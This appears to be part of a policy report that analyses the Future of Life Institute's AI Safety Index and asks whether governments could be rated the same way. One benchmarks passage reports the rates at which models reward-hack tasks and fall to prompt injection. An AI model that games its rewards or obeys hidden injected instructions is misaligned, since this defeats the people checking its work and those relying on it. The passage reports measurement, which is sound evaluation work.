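The choice of which companies to rate can also change the main findings. The 2026 edition made exceptions to its selection rule to include Mistral and DeepSeek, whose V4 model came out too late to count, and both finished at the bottom. Without them, xAI would have been the only company with an F, and the failures would not have spanned three continents. Both exceptions were reasonable, but organisers of a government rating would have to make more of these decisions, under more political pressure.

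One solution is to rate only the jurisdictions that host frontier developers. On the 2026 list, these would be the United States, China and the EU, plus the UK if Google DeepMind counts as British. Rating four governments on 37 indicators would produce 148 items, fewer than half as many as for the companies. Adding separate entries for California, New York and Illinois would raise the total to only 259. Reviewers could read everything, and the organisers could afford a legal specialist for each jurisdiction.

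This is a strong reply, because these governments have the most direct control over the companies that build the most dangerous models. But a ranking of four governments would not mean much. The United States and China differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference explained a gap in safety. A panel would do better to write four detailed assessments and treat the letter grades as a summary.

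The rule would also tie a government's inclusion to the success of its companies. The EU would qualify only through Mistral, so if FLI dropped the company, the EU would lose its place in the government rating, even though the AI Office would still have legal power over American developers. A better rule would include any jurisdiction that hosts a frontier developer or has shown that it can make one change its behaviour.

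### Tests that every company can take

Four of the 37 indicators are sets of benchmarks, and other organisations offer similar tests. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a tracker by the AI safety startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

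The tracker also tests prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise argues for replacing companies' own claims about their safeguards with an independent measure that anyone can check.

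Gaps this large are hard to dismiss as a reviewer's opinion. Benchmarks can also correct reviewers' expectations. In 2026 the panel found Alibaba Cloud's results stronger than expected, and without them it might not have given the company a C- for current harms. Nobody can put a government through the same 25 emergencies and count its failures. A panel that expected the EU to do well would mostly read laws and policy documents, and these probably wouldn't change its mind.

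Still, this condition probably matters least. The other 33 indicators don't use benchmarks, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned in Winter 2025 that benchmarks are narrow and that companies sometimes game them.

Governments could also take some simple tests of their own. The organisers could send each one the same written question, such as which office can order a developer to withdraw a model, and record how long it takes to get a correct answer. This test would cost almost nothing and might be revealing. Governments could also run the same emergency exercise in front of outside observers. The governments that agreed would probably be the better prepared ones, so the organisers would also need to publish which ones refused.

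### Who can act on a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives each company a list of improvements that its management could make. In summer 2025, FLI told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies, which it thought would take relatively modest effort. A chief executive could quickly order that. But if the United States got an F for having no federal law on frontier AI, neither the president nor the leaders of Congress could pass one alone.

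Companies don't always act as one either. The same report advised Google DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team to coordinate better. A year later, Google's lobbying still didn't match the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a similar gap at xAI, which was silent on most policy questions although Elon Musk had personally supported California's SB 1047.

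Google's top management could settle the disagreement, but no official has authority over both Congress and California. A conflict between them can last for years, until a new law or a court decision ends it.

A rating of governments could name the office responsible for each indicator, so that officials would know what they could fix. In the United States, it would grade the Commerce Department on suspending a dangerous model and California's emergency services office on receiving incident reports. The overall national grade would be less useful, because hardly anyone could be held to account for it.

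### Mistral and European law

Timing explains part of the contrast between Mistral's last place and the strength of European law. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Mistral's grade therefore can't show how well the EU enforces its rules.

It does show that the AI Act had not been enough to make Mistral publish a safety framework. But there are several possible reasons. The company may have had too few safety staff, or it may have been waiting to see whether the AI Office would act. The reviewers also said its leaders consistently played down frontier risk.

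It is not even clear which country should get the credit or blame for a company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. The Summer 2025 report described the Western companies as based in the United States and the UK. If Google DeepMind counts as British, the 2026 scores give these national averages:

| Jurisdiction | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 | 2.01 |
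| United States | 4 | 1.73 |
| China | 3 | 0.74 |
| EU | 1 | 0.33 |

Moving one company is enough to put the UK, which has no frontier AI law, in first place. That ranking does not show that regulation makes companies less safe.

Company grades could still provide some evidence about a regime if reviewers compared them over time. Suppose Mistral publishes a framework and the results of outside tests soon after the AI Office asks for them. FLI has kept its indicators fairly stable, so the improvement would show up in the Index, and the timing would suggest that European law had helped.

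Reviewers could also compare how one company behaves under different governments. If a developer gives the EU's AI Office information that it refuses to give other governments, the EU's legal powers are probably the reason, because the company's general attitude to safety can't explain the difference. This comparison would reveal more about European regulation than Mistral's overall grade does.

### Chinese companies and Chinese rules

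The three Chinese companies are subject to the same national law, yet Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek only 0.47. Chinese regulation therefore can't fully explain their ratings, though the Future of Life Institute gave it as the main reason for all three.

The companies' own conduct and results must explain much of the gap. Reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher in the safety frameworks domain because both had dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek also did much worse on the benchmarks than Alibaba Cloud. If each company received about the same credit for Chinese law, it was probably no more than DeepSeek's total of 0.47, which is an F. This is only a rough ceiling, because the reviewers did not grade the law and the companies separately.

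FLI's briefing on Chinese rules shows how difficult it would be to separate different kinds of rules. The 2026 briefing took up about two pages, with a further summary for each domain. It sorted the rules into five groups: binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. But a voluntary standard on the security of generative AI services, for example, works in practice much like a binding rule.

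The Future of Life Institute said it was not obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and standards, which are common in China. It summarised the rules in a two-page briefing and left reviewers to decide. This was a sensible way to make the company grades fairer. In a rating of governments, however, the briefing would become the main evidence, and two pages are not enough to grade the Chinese state. Reviewers would also need to know how officials apply the rules, and they would need equally detailed information on every other country.

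Reviewers could credit the state for what it makes companies do and the company for what it does beyond that. China would get the credit for labels on AI-generated content. Anthropic would get some of the credit for the UK AI Security Institute's access to its unreleased models, because British law did not require it. Credit is harder to assign when a company obeys a draft rule to stay on good terms with officials. Reviewers could give the state partial credit if several companies changed their behaviour soon after the draft appeared.

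### States with chips or data centres but no frontier developer

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines used to produce them. A rating that covered only the home countries of the companies in the Index would leave out both Taiwan and the Netherlands. Rating "every country" might still leave out Taiwan, because the usual total of 195 consists of the 193 members of the United Nations and two observers, and Taiwan is neither.

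Data centres can give a country influence too. A government could require their operators to report very large training runs, or order them to shut down a system in an emergency. These powers achieve less if the developer can move the work to another country, so a host with one large data centre and no agreement with its neighbours may have less influence than its hardware suggests.

States without frontier developers are hard to grade because many of the usual questions don't fit them. A country with no such developers and no rules for them might still earn a B for its control of hardware and another B for its emergency planning. If the rating has six equally weighted domains and the country gets an F in the other four, its average is 1.0, a D, but if reviewers leave those four out, it is 3.0, a B.

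The D would penalize the country for not regulating companies it doesn't have, and the B would put it level with a government that had done well on all six domains. Leaving domains out would also be too generous to a country with a large market, because that country could set rules for foreign developers that want to sell there, as the EU does. A small country has much less leverage, since a developer could refuse to comply and lose few customers.

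Comparing states that have similar influence would be fairer. An index could grade Taiwan and the Netherlands on how they use their control over chip production, and the United States on both that and its developers. Readers would lose the simplicity of a single league table, but that table would have been misleading.

### Federations

The United States is difficult to rate because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not. If reviewers looked only at federal law, they would miss the rules that matter most to developers. If they averaged all fifty states, they would give California's law too little weight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so its law can matter more than the absence of one in dozens of other states.

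Giving the whole country full credit for California's law would be too generous, because Congress can override state laws, which makes a state reporting duty less secure than a federal one. In late 2025 some politicians wanted to use the annual defence bill to override such laws. The Center for AI Safety reported a poll in which 57% of American voters opposed the idea and 19% supported it. More than 200 lawmakers also urged congressional leaders to drop it. FLI still listed all three state laws in its 2026 report.

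State law also leaves out the federal export controls behind the suspension of Fable 5. An index would have to grade both California and the federal government to cover these controls and California's incident reports.

The EU, by contrast, makes the main rules for frontier AI, but its members keep their own armies and intelligence services, and the Dutch government decides on export licences for many of ASML's chipmaking machines. Grading the 27 members separately would count the AI Act 27 times, while grading only the EU would leave out some of the most important decisions about chips. China is simpler to grade because, according to the Future of Life Institute, local rules in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen mostly promote the AI industry, and national law prevails if they conflict with it.

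The most useful thing to rate would be the full set of rules and powers that apply to a developer in a particular place. For a developer in California, reviewers would look at the state's reporting duties together with federal testing and the federal power to suspend a model. The grading sheet should show which level of government holds each power and whether another level could take it away. An American developer's duty to report a serious incident to California would then earn credit, with a note that Congress could abolish it.

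## How the grades were received and whether they change conduct

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants its grades to change how companies behave as well as inform the public. Yoshua Bengio told Time in 2024 that the Index could encourage companies to copy their more responsible competitors, and FLI's website describes the goal as a "race to the top". Companies have since made some of the improvements FLI asked for, though new laws probably explain much of this. They have also dropped commitments that mattered more than those improvements.

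### Headlines and company replies

Most press coverage of the first edition focused on the low grades. The Future of Life Institute's list of coverage includes "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety" from IEEE Spectrum and a Tom's Guide headline about Meta's F. Max Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose was to give companies an incentive to improve, not to shame anybody. The companies said little in public, and none of the six gave Time a comment.

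In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian that the Index did not take all of the company's safety work into account. Some coverage of that edition also mixed up the Index's domains. *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology outlet Bug, attributed OpenAI's lead on current harms partly to its published whistleblowing policy, which counts towards the governance grade instead.

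*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, said that company practices fell "far short of emerging global standards". The Philadelphia Inquirer borrowed that phrase almost unchanged to open *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). In *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, Lee (2025) told Los Angeles Times readers not to bet on AI companies keeping humanity safe. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. xAI sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automatic reply.

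In 2026 the headlines focused more on broken promises than on low grades. Axios and the public radio programme Here & Now, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), both led with the weakened commitments. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) led with the possible role of Anthropic's technology in the Minab school strike.

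A reader couldn't have guessed either finding from the scorecard, where Anthropic's grades for current harms and safety frameworks both went up. The public therefore learned more from FLI's written findings than from its letter grades, and the same would probably be true of a rating of governments.

Journalists can also get a ranking wrong. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story by the news agency AFP, swapped two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, warning business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use and are better for judging a supplier's governance than for choosing a product.

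### Credit for disclosure

The most common objection to ratings like this one is that they reward companies for what they publish rather than for how safe they are. A company that runs excellent tests in private gets no more credit than one that runs none.

The Future of Life Institute largely concedes this, and says that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor safety practice. It limits the Index to subjects on which companies publish enough to compare, so the Index leaves out how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft. This is a serious omission, because a thief could remove the safeguards that the rest of the Index measures.

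EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, made a similar complaint about Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which it said gave too much weight to things that companies can easily fix "on paper without making real change". FLI's index is less exposed to this criticism because it includes benchmark results and reports of real harm. But a company can still produce a whistleblowing policy, a behaviour specification and a completed survey in a few weeks without making any model safer.

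It still seems right to give no credit for tests that nobody outside the company can see, because a company that builds a dangerous product should have to show that the product is safe. But FLI's structure can penalise a company twice for publishing nothing about its tests, first with a poor grade for risk assessment and again under information sharing.

The University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024) reports that one outside expert, John McDermid, who directs a centre on the safety of autonomous systems, was not surprised by the first edition's low scores.

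### Does the standard suit only closed Western companies?

Mistral has made the most direct complaint of any rated company. After coming last in 2026, it told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. In a fuller statement to Axios, it argued that the Index penalises open models. Mistral's customers can download its models, fine-tune them and add whatever safety controls they need. The company said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk, and that open models are a check on it.

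Part of this argument is strong, because the Future of Life Institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms that its current harms domain does not capture. If Mistral's approach does reduce that danger, the company gets no credit for it in that domain.

But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's low grade. A company with open models can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous abilities before release and set up a channel for whistleblowers. It arguably has more reason to test, since it cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. Mistral also sent nothing to the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, although it is based in a G7 country. Tegmark told AFP that the company did not respond to FLI's survey even though "we reached out many, many times".

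Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of AGI as a "pseudo-religious endeavor". He may be right that some large companies use such warnings to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. But Mistral was always going to lose marks on an index built on taking catastrophic risk seriously, so its deeper disagreement is with the purpose of the Index rather than its fit with open models.

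Publishing a model's weights also doesn't make a company open about everything else. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero on disclosing which web crawler it uses to collect training data and how website owners can opt out. However, EleutherAI noted that openly released models scored higher than closed ones on Stanford's transparency index, despite what it saw as a bias against them. A rating based mainly on transparency might therefore give open models better grades than FLI's does.

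FLI replies that the grades do not divide neatly between companies with open models and those with closed ones. In 2026 the top four were American companies with closed models, but xAI is also American and closed, and it scored close to DeepSeek. Tegmark told Krishan that he wouldn't speculate about whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest". Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

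The Chinese companies have a better case than Mistral. In a personal blog post about the Summer 2025 edition, Amin argued that Western-centric safety standards fail to address how companies develop AI elsewhere. FLI had already conceded much of this and has since added its notes on Chinese regulation. But the G7 indicator still appears in the grading sheets for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with a note that they are not based in a G7 country. Reviewers can ignore an indicator that doesn't apply to a company, but it would be simpler for FLI to leave it blank.

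A rating of governments would face a stronger form of the same objection. States can reject the standard as foreign, and some would say FLI was grading them on how closely they resemble California or the EU. The best defence would be to grade governments on what they can do in an emergency rather than on which type of law they have passed.

### A campaigner as grader

FLI campaigns on the same questions it asks reviewers to grade, and two of the index's indicators concern FLI directly: endorsement of its October 2025 Superintelligence Statement and replies to its survey. The table shows both as of the Summer 2026 edition.

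| Company | Superintelligence Statement | FLI's survey | Information sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 staff, no leaders | Answered | B+ |
| OpenAI | 4 staff, no leaders | Answered | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 5 staff, no leaders | Answered | B- |
| Meta | None | Answered | D+ |
| Z.ai | Chief executive | Answered | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | No answer | D |
| xAI | None | No answer | D |
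| DeepSeek | None | No answer | D- |
| Mistral | None | No answer | D- |

The reviewers don't seem to have given the statement much weight. Z.ai did everything FLI asked for on these two indicators but got the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which met neither.

The indicators could still change a company's grade when its score is close to a cutoff. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators in the domain the same weight, the difference between an A and an F on the statement alone would change the overall score by 0.07 points. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 in that edition. Nobody can show that its refusal to endorse the statement kept it from the higher grade, and FLI can't rule that out without publishing the reviewers' reasoning.

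FLI justifies the indicator by saying that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if it comes from the leadership. That is true, but many people who worry about catastrophic risk reject a ban on superintelligence as unworkable, and a company could hold that view and still have excellent safety practices. The survey indicator is even harder to justify. FLI's scorecard already has a separate row showing who answered, and companies that didn't answer lose credit in other domains anyway because reviewers know less about them.

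FLI's campaigning also affects how it presents the results. In the press release for the Winter 2025 Index, Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", and FLI noted that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the Superintelligence Statement. In an interview for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark used the grades to argue for "an FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines. FLI's home page lists the Index among its recent projects, alongside Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules.

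None of this makes the grades wrong. Organisations that care about a problem are often the ones willing to measure it. Transparency International, for example, campaigns against corruption and publishes the best-known ranking of countries on it. Outside reviewers also assign the grades, and FLI publishes the evidence they read. However, the limitations section of its 2026 report discusses the reviewers' backgrounds without mentioning FLI's own advocacy.

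FLI also works with some of the governments it might rate. In 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. If FLI rated American states, it would be grading a partner. FLI could remove the two indicators about itself from the company Index, but the only way to remove this conflict from a government index would be to hand the project to someone else.

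### Changes that followed an edition

Tegmark says companies are taking the Index more seriously. In December 2025 he told Kulp that four of the five American companies now answered the survey, and cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as progress. In 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As FLI's chair, he has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can check what companies did but not what they discuss internally.

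| Change | Evidence for an effect of the Index | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy by Summer 2025 | FLI grades companies on it | Press reports in 2024 about restrictive terms |
| Google DeepMind disclosed details of its whistleblowing policy in Winter 2025 | It did so in answers to FLI's survey | Few |
| Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy by Summer 2026 | FLI had recommended it in July 2025 | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
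| Meta answered the survey for the 2026 edition | FLI runs the survey | New leadership |
| Meta rose from sixth to fourth in 2026 | FLI grades the framework that Meta improved | New leadership, new laws and competitors' falling scores |
| Five companies published or updated safety frameworks by Summer 2026 | FLI grades the frameworks | Legal deadlines and promises made at the Seoul summit |

The OpenAI case is weak evidence that the Index changes conduct. The press reports appeared in May 2024, seven months before FLI published its first grades, so OpenAI already had a strong reason to show that it had changed.

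Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is better evidence that grades can change conduct. Of the four companies that FLI had advised to publish their policies, only Anthropic had done so a year later. SB 53 gave every frontier developer a reason to pay attention to whistleblowers, and all four companies received FLI's advice, so neither alone explains the difference. Most likely, a grade helps push a company towards something it was already fairly willing to do.

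Meta rose to fourth place in 2026 with a score of 1.32, but its previous score of 1.10 would also have been enough because Z.ai and xAI had both fallen below it. Meta did improve somewhat, since its new framework covers more catastrophic risks, but this followed its 2025 leadership reshuffle. Alexandr Wang, who now runs its superintelligence work, had warned before he joined that such systems could help "rogue actors" build biological weapons. Meta probably hired him to catch up with its competitors rather than to raise its grade from FLI.

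The new safety frameworks appeared close to legal deadlines, so law is the strongest rival explanation for them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, legislation now uses company frameworks as a source and point of reference. Ratings may therefore have an indirect effect by showing legislators what a good framework looks like, which can help them require every company to write one.

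Survey participation no longer shows a clear upward trend. Five companies answered in Winter 2025 and five in Summer 2026, with Meta taking the place of xAI.

The scores show either improvement or decline, depending on which edition the comparison starts from. Of the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, seven scored lower in the second. But of the seven companies that FLI rated in Summer 2025, six scored higher a year later. Changes to the panel and the indicators also affected the scores, so they are poor evidence of whether the Index works.

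### Commitments that the grades did not protect

The Index did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pause commitments. Anthropic had the most reputation to lose because it had come first in all three earlier editions. It weakened its commitment in February 2026 and came first again in the July edition.

In 2025, a company also dropped a practice that the index had praised. According to Bug, Anthropic stood out in the July edition partly because it did not train on user data, but it reversed that policy the following month.

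To avoid these failures, companies would have to give up something valuable. A company can publish a policy quickly, but pausing could lose it billions of dollars and its lead, and user data and military contracts are valuable too. A letter grade probably can't outweigh incentives that large.

FLI doesn't claim that the Index can change companies' conduct. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the 2026 edition, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is "in itself inadequate" and that companies will keep taking back their promises. Tegmark said that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race, and that only binding standards for everyone can solve the problem. If they are right, the Index is mainly useful for showing the public and legislators that voluntary promises don't last.

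Other evidence suggests that pressure from ratings can fade. Stanford researchers have published a transparency rating of leading AI developers since 2023. Stanford HAI reports that these developers' transparency improved in 2024 but declined in 2025, so being rated was not enough to preserve the gains.

Companies might have retreated even further without the Index. FLI could test its influence better by listing every recommendation it makes, then recording in the next edition which ones each company carried out and which ones the law had since come to require. If companies often adopted recommendations that no law required, that would be decent evidence that the Index has an effect.

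### Do governments respond to rankings?

There is better research on rankings of states than on ratings of AI companies. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied the US State Department's annual report, which grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also if the State Department put them on its watch list. They argue that published indicators put social pressure on governments by making states easy to compare.

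This is encouraging for a rating of governments on AI, but the grader in this case was the United States. Countries in the lowest tier could lose some American aid, so their governments risked more than embarrassment. A nonprofit could not make a similar threat. The outcome was also the passing of a law, which is easier than enforcing one.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is closer to a case of pressure from publicity alone. It ranked about 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company, for example by counting the steps needed to register one. The Bank had no authority over these rules. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments still changed their regulations in response to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so.

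In one of their cases, Narendra Modi's government set out to get India into the top 50 and divided the work among several ministries. India climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. This shows that a ranking can hold a large state's attention for years, which FLI has struggled to do with some companies.

India's rise in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking doesn't show that doing business there became easier to the same degree. Doing Business mostly measured the rules in a country's largest business city, or its two largest for the most populous countries. India's government could therefore climb quickly by concentrating on Mumbai and Delhi. A government could similarly raise its AI grade by passing laws that it never enforced.

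Doshi, Kelley and Simmons also ran an experiment with professional investors, whose results supported the idea that the Doing Business ranking affected how investors saw a country. This probably matters a lot, because governments wanted to rank higher partly to attract foreign investment. A high grade for controlling dangerous AI would offer no such reward, and some investors would read it as a warning about strict regulation. Governments would therefore probably work less hard to improve an AI safety grade than the evidence from Doing Business suggests.

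### How Doing Business ended

Doing Business also shows what can happen when governments care too much about a ranking. In August 2020 the World Bank paused the report's publication because of irregularities in the data. A review found problems with the figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior leaders had pressured staff to improve China's score while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and wanted China's support. The staff changed some of the data, and China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the ranking when it released the findings.

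The cause was partly that China wanted a better rank, but also that the Bank needed something from a government it was rating. FLI is less exposed to this kind of pressure because a private gift endowed it, but it wants laws from the governments it would rate and cooperation from some of them. An official might not need to threaten anyone if FLI's staff already knew that a bad grade could endanger a bill they had worked on for a year.

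Some features of the Index would make tampering harder. FLI publishes its grading sheets, so an outside expert could notice that an entry about Chinese law was wrong. Its letter grades also cover wide ranges, so a small change in the evidence usually doesn't change the grade, whereas in a numerical ranking of 190 economies it can move a country several places.

But keeping individual grades confidential would make it easier to hide that someone had persuaded a reviewer to raise a government's grade, because outsiders would see only the average. A rating of governments would need an independent auditor with access to the individual grades, even if the public never saw them.

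### Who could put pressure on a government

Staff can pressure a company in ways that have no close equivalent for a state. An AI researcher who dislikes a company's safety record can take valuable skills to a competitor. The 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the Superintelligence Statement show that some staff want more restraint than their leaders do, though they are a tiny share of the workforce. Civil servants can resign or speak to the press, but they usually can't do the same job for a rival government.

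Customers have more power, if they choose to use it. eWeek advised corporate buyers to ask AI suppliers for test results, incident-handling procedures and an explanation of any important change to their safety commitments. A large bank that made these a condition of its contract might do more to change a company's conduct than another D grade would. Customers can also press for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Shareholders can put pressure on a company by questioning its management or replacing its board. States have no shareholders, although foreign investors can influence them by taking their money elsewhere.

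Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, so an opposition party could easily use a bad grade against the government, especially after an accident. This depends on voters caring about catastrophic risk when they choose between parties, and most elections are decided by other issues. It would not work at all where people can't vote the government out, so China's leaders would face much less of this pressure than those of the United States or the EU's member states.

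Other governments may therefore be the more important audience. They can raise a poor grade in negotiations or make cooperation depend on better safeguards, whether the graded government is a democracy or an autocracy. As with the human trafficking report, a grade has much more influence when a powerful state attaches consequences to it. But a government could also use the grade selectively against a rival it already wanted to pressure, which would give the rival a good excuse to dismiss the whole rating as political.

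Some governments might welcome a low grade. A country that wanted to attract AI developers could point to an F from safety campaigners as proof that it would leave developers alone. A rating would be more likely to influence governments that already claim to take the danger seriously, particularly on changes that are easy to make. Few ministers whose country had hosted an AI safety summit would want to explain why it couldn't name the official who could order a dangerous model offline.

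## Existing attempts to score government policy on AI safety

FLI scored government policies on AI thirteen months before it first graded companies. Since then, a research group in Beijing has rated 40 countries on AI safety, and one researcher has scored 21 laws, codes and declarations. None of these projects used a panel of outside graders, as the Index does, and anyone who wants to rate governments can learn from their mistakes.

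### FLI's scorecard of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published two days before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, compares 17 proposals for governing AI in a table. It lists drafts of the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order (which his successor revoked in January 2025), Chinese policy and UK guidance alongside Anthropic's safety framework, several campaigners' proposals and a magazine article. FLI marked each proposal yes or no in twelve columns. It thanked Peter Park of MIT for the research but named no outside reviewers.

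Six of the columns concern binding measures: registration of AI systems, third-party audits, a requirement that developers show a system is safe, numerical limits on risk, legal liability, and caps on computing power. Another covers safety requirements of any kind, including voluntary ones. In three more, a proposal gets a tick if it does not exempt open-source models, large language models or military AI, respectively. The last two are for proposing an international regulator and for not wanting AI to replace humanity.

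FLI printed no totals, but counting the ticks for some of the proposals gives these results:

| Proposal | All 12 columns | Six columns on binding measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK government guidance | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic's safety framework | 5 | 0 |
| Biden's executive order | 6 | 1 |
| French revision of the EU AI Act | 6 | 3 |
| Chinese AI policy | 7 | 2 |
| Compromise draft of the EU AI Act | 8 | 3 |
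| FLI's own policy | 11 | 5 |
| Proposal by the campaign group PauseAI | 11 | 5 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" | 12 | 6 |

The totals mean little unless readers know the criteria behind them. The UK guidance got five ticks, though it proposed no binding measures. Three were for not exempting anyone from its requirements, which were voluntary, and one was for not advocating the replacement of humanity. Sixteen of the 17 proposals got that last tick, including a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that got no others.

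Very different policies can also get the same total. Biden's order and the French revision of the AI Act both got six ticks. The French version would have required audits and made developers show that their systems were safe, but it exempted large language models, which include the systems FLI was most worried about. Biden's order covered those models but required little more than registration.

The table is most useful for comparing two versions of the same law. The French revision differs from the compromise draft in only two columns, the exemptions for open-source models and for large language models, so a legislator could see at a glance what the French government wanted to remove.

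FLI's own policy scored near the top, as might be expected, since FLI chose the columns and published its policy in the same document. At least one of its ticks was generous. FLI defined the column on quantitative risk bounds as requiring numerical limits on risk or harm, but its policy only tells national authorities to keep the risk below "authorized levels" and gives no number. FLI was stricter with itself on computing power, where it withheld the tick because its policy sets triggers for extra checks rather than caps. A national authority would have to approve a developer's safety plan once a system used 10²⁶ computing operations, and an international agency would have to do so at 10²⁷.

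Yudkowsky's article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the only entry with all twelve ticks. FLI may have assumed that a ban includes every weaker measure. But the method favours whoever demands the most, which helps campaigners because, unlike governments, they don't have to get their proposals through a legislature and then pay for them. Government texts got at most eight ticks, while campaigners' proposals for binding rules all got at least eight.

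Readers also could not easily check the marks, because FLI linked to many of the proposals without quoting the passages its marks were based on. For example, FLI credited the compromise draft of the AI Act with calling for a global body to oversee AI, although the bodies the Act sets up are European. There may be a good reason for that mark.

FLI abandoned most of this method for the Index. It now rates only companies, and it has outside reviewers grade them, gives those reviewers the evidence and allows partial credit. Partial credit matters because a yes-or-no score can't distinguish an audit law like Illinois's from one that lets a company choose a friendly auditor. FLI still grades partly against its own ideas, though, since the Index includes its superintelligence statement.

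The scorecard's comparison with regulators of other industries is worth keeping. At the bottom of the table, FLI added the American regulators of medicines, aviation and nuclear power, each with six ticks. They give readers an absolute standard they already know. It is easier to explain to a minister that the aviation regulator makes manufacturers prove their aircraft are safe than to explain why the country got a D+.

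### Forty countries and one empty pillar

The closest thing to an AI Safety Index for countries comes from Beijing. In *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences scored 40 countries out of 100. They built it on the AGILE Index, their broader rating of AI governance. It has six subject areas, which they call pillars:

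| Pillar | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | A UN agency's cybersecurity index and the number of AI incidents |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes and similar bodies |
| Governance instruments | Laws, and technical or policy frameworks |
| Research | AI safety papers and patents |
| International participation | Ten declarations, meetings and commitments |
| Existential safety preemption | Government strategy (60%) and company grades (40%) |

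The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the UK with 74.6 and China with 72.7. The Netherlands was twelfth with 40.2, far ahead of the next country, Argentina, with 27.9. The remaining countries scored close together, down to Peru's 15.8, so small differences in the evidence could easily have moved many of them several places.

The pillar on existential safety is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it contained very little. Zeng and colleagues found no government strategy for existential risk in any of the 40 countries, so every government scored zero on the part that made up 60% of the pillar's score. The other 40% came from the grades that companies received for existential safety in FLI's first Index. The United States was scored on Anthropic's D+, OpenAI's D-, and Fs for xAI and Meta; the UK on Google DeepMind's D; and China on Zhipu AI's F.

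The only differences between countries on existential risk therefore came from company grades. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they combined the four American grades. Those grades average 0.5 on FLI's scale, below the UK's 1.0, but the United States would lead with 1.3 if only its best company counted. Neither result would measure what the two governments had done.

Giving every government a zero can be a fair warning, but it doesn't help anyone compare them. If only a complete strategy counts, a government also has no reason to take a first step. A better set of questions would include steps that a few governments have already taken, such as naming an office that can stop a model or running an exercise on loss of control.

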